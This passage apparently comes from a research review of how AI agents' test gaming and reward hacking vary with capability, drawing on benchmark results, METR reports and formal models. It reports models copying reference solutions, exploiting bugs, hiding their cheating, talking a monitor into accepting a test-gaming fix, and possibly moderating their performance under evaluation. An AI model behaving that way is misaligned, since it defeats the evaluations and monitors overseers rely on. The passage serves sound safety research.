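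Differences in which tasks the newest models passed do not fully explain the later fall. Fable 5.1 passed 36 of the 49 tasks, and Fable 5 had a confirmed exploit on 67% of those 36. The most common exploit was copying the reference solution from the project's version history. Across all five benchmarks, cases of this exploit fell from 33 with Fable 5 to 7 with Fable 5.1, and from 84 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 with GPT-6 Astra. But Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the internet or version histories, and they caution that this may have contributed to the fall.

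The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model in METR's evaluation. It exploited bugs, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal its cheating. METR normally measures capability by a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. If researchers count exploits as successes, a model that cheats more will seem more capable, which creates a correlation between measured capability and gaming even if skill has no effect on cheating.

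For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a summary of that report, states that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. Cheating was therefore common among very capable agents on long tasks, but this figure doesn't show whether less capable agents would have cheated more or less.

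### What else changes with capability

Developers usually change a model's safety training at the same time as its capability. If safety training changes h₀, the amount of gaming without any pressure, by Δh₀, the total change in gaming in the quadratic example is

[Δh₀ + β(Δa − kΔc)]/(1 − k²).

A fall in gaming could therefore come from a large reduction in h₀ even if the capability term is positive.

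In Thaman's results, the correlation between task success and gaming across the thirteen models is only 0.26, but it rises to 0.61 without Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, neither of which gamed on the standard tasks. Opus 4.5 and o3 had almost the same success rate (88.5% and 87.9%), but o3 gamed 11.8% of the time. Differences in training probably explain much of this contrast, though the comparison does not isolate the effect of safety training.

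Changing the prompt can also greatly change how often a model games its tasks without changing its capability. In one version of ImpossibleBench, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when Zhong and colleagues replaced their loosest prompt with their strictest, which told the model to stop and report any flawed tests. The prompts made no significant difference to performance on the original tasks. On a different set of tasks, letting models stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The ranking of models by cheating rate can therefore depend on the instructions.

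Opportunities to cheat also differ, so a ranking from one benchmark may not hold on another. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the impossible tasks based on real software projects but only 2.9% of those based on programming contests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the lowest average rates in TextArena (9.5%) but the second-highest in BAITBENCH (69.4%).

An agent can also have a low gaming rate because it often barely attempts the task. Kimi K2.5 had by far the lowest rate in BAITBENCH, at 20.8%, but it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. In the other 79, its rate was 46.8%. Improving such an agent could increase gaming by making it attempt the task more often.

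A more capable agent may also cheat in ways that are harder to detect. When Zhong and colleagues asked language models to identify known cheats, the models caught 86% to 89% on programming-contest tasks but only 42% to 65% on software projects. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 persuaded the monitor that code written to satisfy a faulty test was there for compatibility with older software. Suppose a weak agent games 15% of the time and a monitor catches 87% of cases, while a stronger agent games 20% of the time and the monitor catches 50%. The stronger agent would seem to game less, with a measured rate of 10% compared with 13% for the weak agent.

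Checking a small sample by hand may not reveal this. Thaman audited 50 runs in which the automatic classifier had found no exploit, and the audit found none either. But if 5% of such runs contained an exploit, a sample of 50 would have an 8% chance of including none. For many models, 5% is higher than the rate of gaming that the classifier reported.

Better detection can also make gaming appear to increase over time when it has not. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that METR had improved its automatic monitors for cheating, so older measurements may miss cheats that newer monitors would catch. The report also warns that capable models may moderate their performance in evaluations. ImpossibleBench and TextArena mostly avoid the detection problem, because passing an impossible test or opening a planted file leaves a clear record.

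### A capability threshold?

Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start to undermine the evaluation. In their base model, the agent takes the evaluation as given, and a larger effort budget improves every kind of quality. They then let the agent spend some of its budget on making its outputs harder to assess. They conjecture that it will do this only above some critical budget. They reason that productive effort is extremely valuable at first but has diminishing returns, so undermining the evaluation eventually becomes the better use of effort.

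They also conjecture a "capability trap", a range of budgets above the threshold in which more capability makes the true outcome worse. A small example shows both the threshold and the trap. Suppose x units of productive effort create 2√x units of quality, each worth one point, and the agent can gain one unearned point by using 3 units to mislead the evaluator. With a budget of B, the agent scores 2√B if it works honestly and 2√(B − 3) + 1 if it misleads the evaluator. Honest work scores higher until B is about 10.6. When the agent starts to mislead the evaluator, true quality drops from 6.5 to 5.5, and it does not return to 6.5 until B reaches about 13.6.

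Wang and Huang have not proved either conjecture. Their argument implies that the balance shifts from production to manipulation at some budget, but not that it shifts only once, so an agent might return to honest work at a higher budget. They acknowledge that this step is missing.

A more basic problem is that the base model gives the agent no reason to hide a scored dimension from the evaluator. Every scored dimension adds to the agent's payoff, so hiding one would only reduce it. The conjectures therefore require a further assumption, such as that the evaluator gives credit for work it cannot check, which human and automatic evaluators may well do. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to hide what it did are the kind of behaviour the conjectures concern, but they do not show that a threshold exists.

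### Why a little optimization may help

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved results about agents capable enough to find the best policy for a proxy that depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. Their baseline is the best policy someone could choose without any information about the environment or the true reward. For example, an untrained robot might fall over and lie still, which is useless but does little harm. They call an outcome catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a threshold V, which is no higher than the baseline's.

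Their main theorem states how much a proxy must reveal about the true reward for an extremely capable agent to reach the threshold. The minimum number of bits is

(1/p) × D.

Here p is the highest chance the agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability q, where q is the average true reward from optimizing an unrelated objective, plus half that reward's standard deviation.

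For example, if V is 0.5, q is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the proxy must carry about four million bits. A human choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so developers would need at least four million comparisons. Collecting that many is possible, though it is 40 times as many as Gao and colleagues used. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would be too large to meet in practice, because an outcome is a long record of everything the agent observes and any particular record is very hard to bring about.

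The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning about one gives no information about another. An extension lets groups of outcomes share a reward, but human preferences are probably much more regular than either version allows. The theorem also covers only an agent at the limit of capability, so it does not prove that outcomes get steadily worse as capability increases.

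The paper's "Goldilocks' Law" concerns agents under limited optimization pressure. The agent follows a tilted policy that starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies. Marklund and colleagues proved that for any limit on the proxy's bits, however small, some proxy within that limit and some positive level of pressure produce a better expected outcome than the baseline, provided only that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. The covariance identity helps explain why. A little pressure raises average true value if the proxy and true value covary positively among the starting policies, and this can happen even with a very uninformative proxy.

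The law does not guarantee that a developer's existing proxy will help, nor does it identify the right amount of pressure. The paper's illustrative curve rises and then falls, but the theorem does not prove that the curve has only one peak. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly at every level of pressure, so limiting "capability" here means limiting how far the agent moves from its starting policy, not making it less skilled at gaming or honest work.
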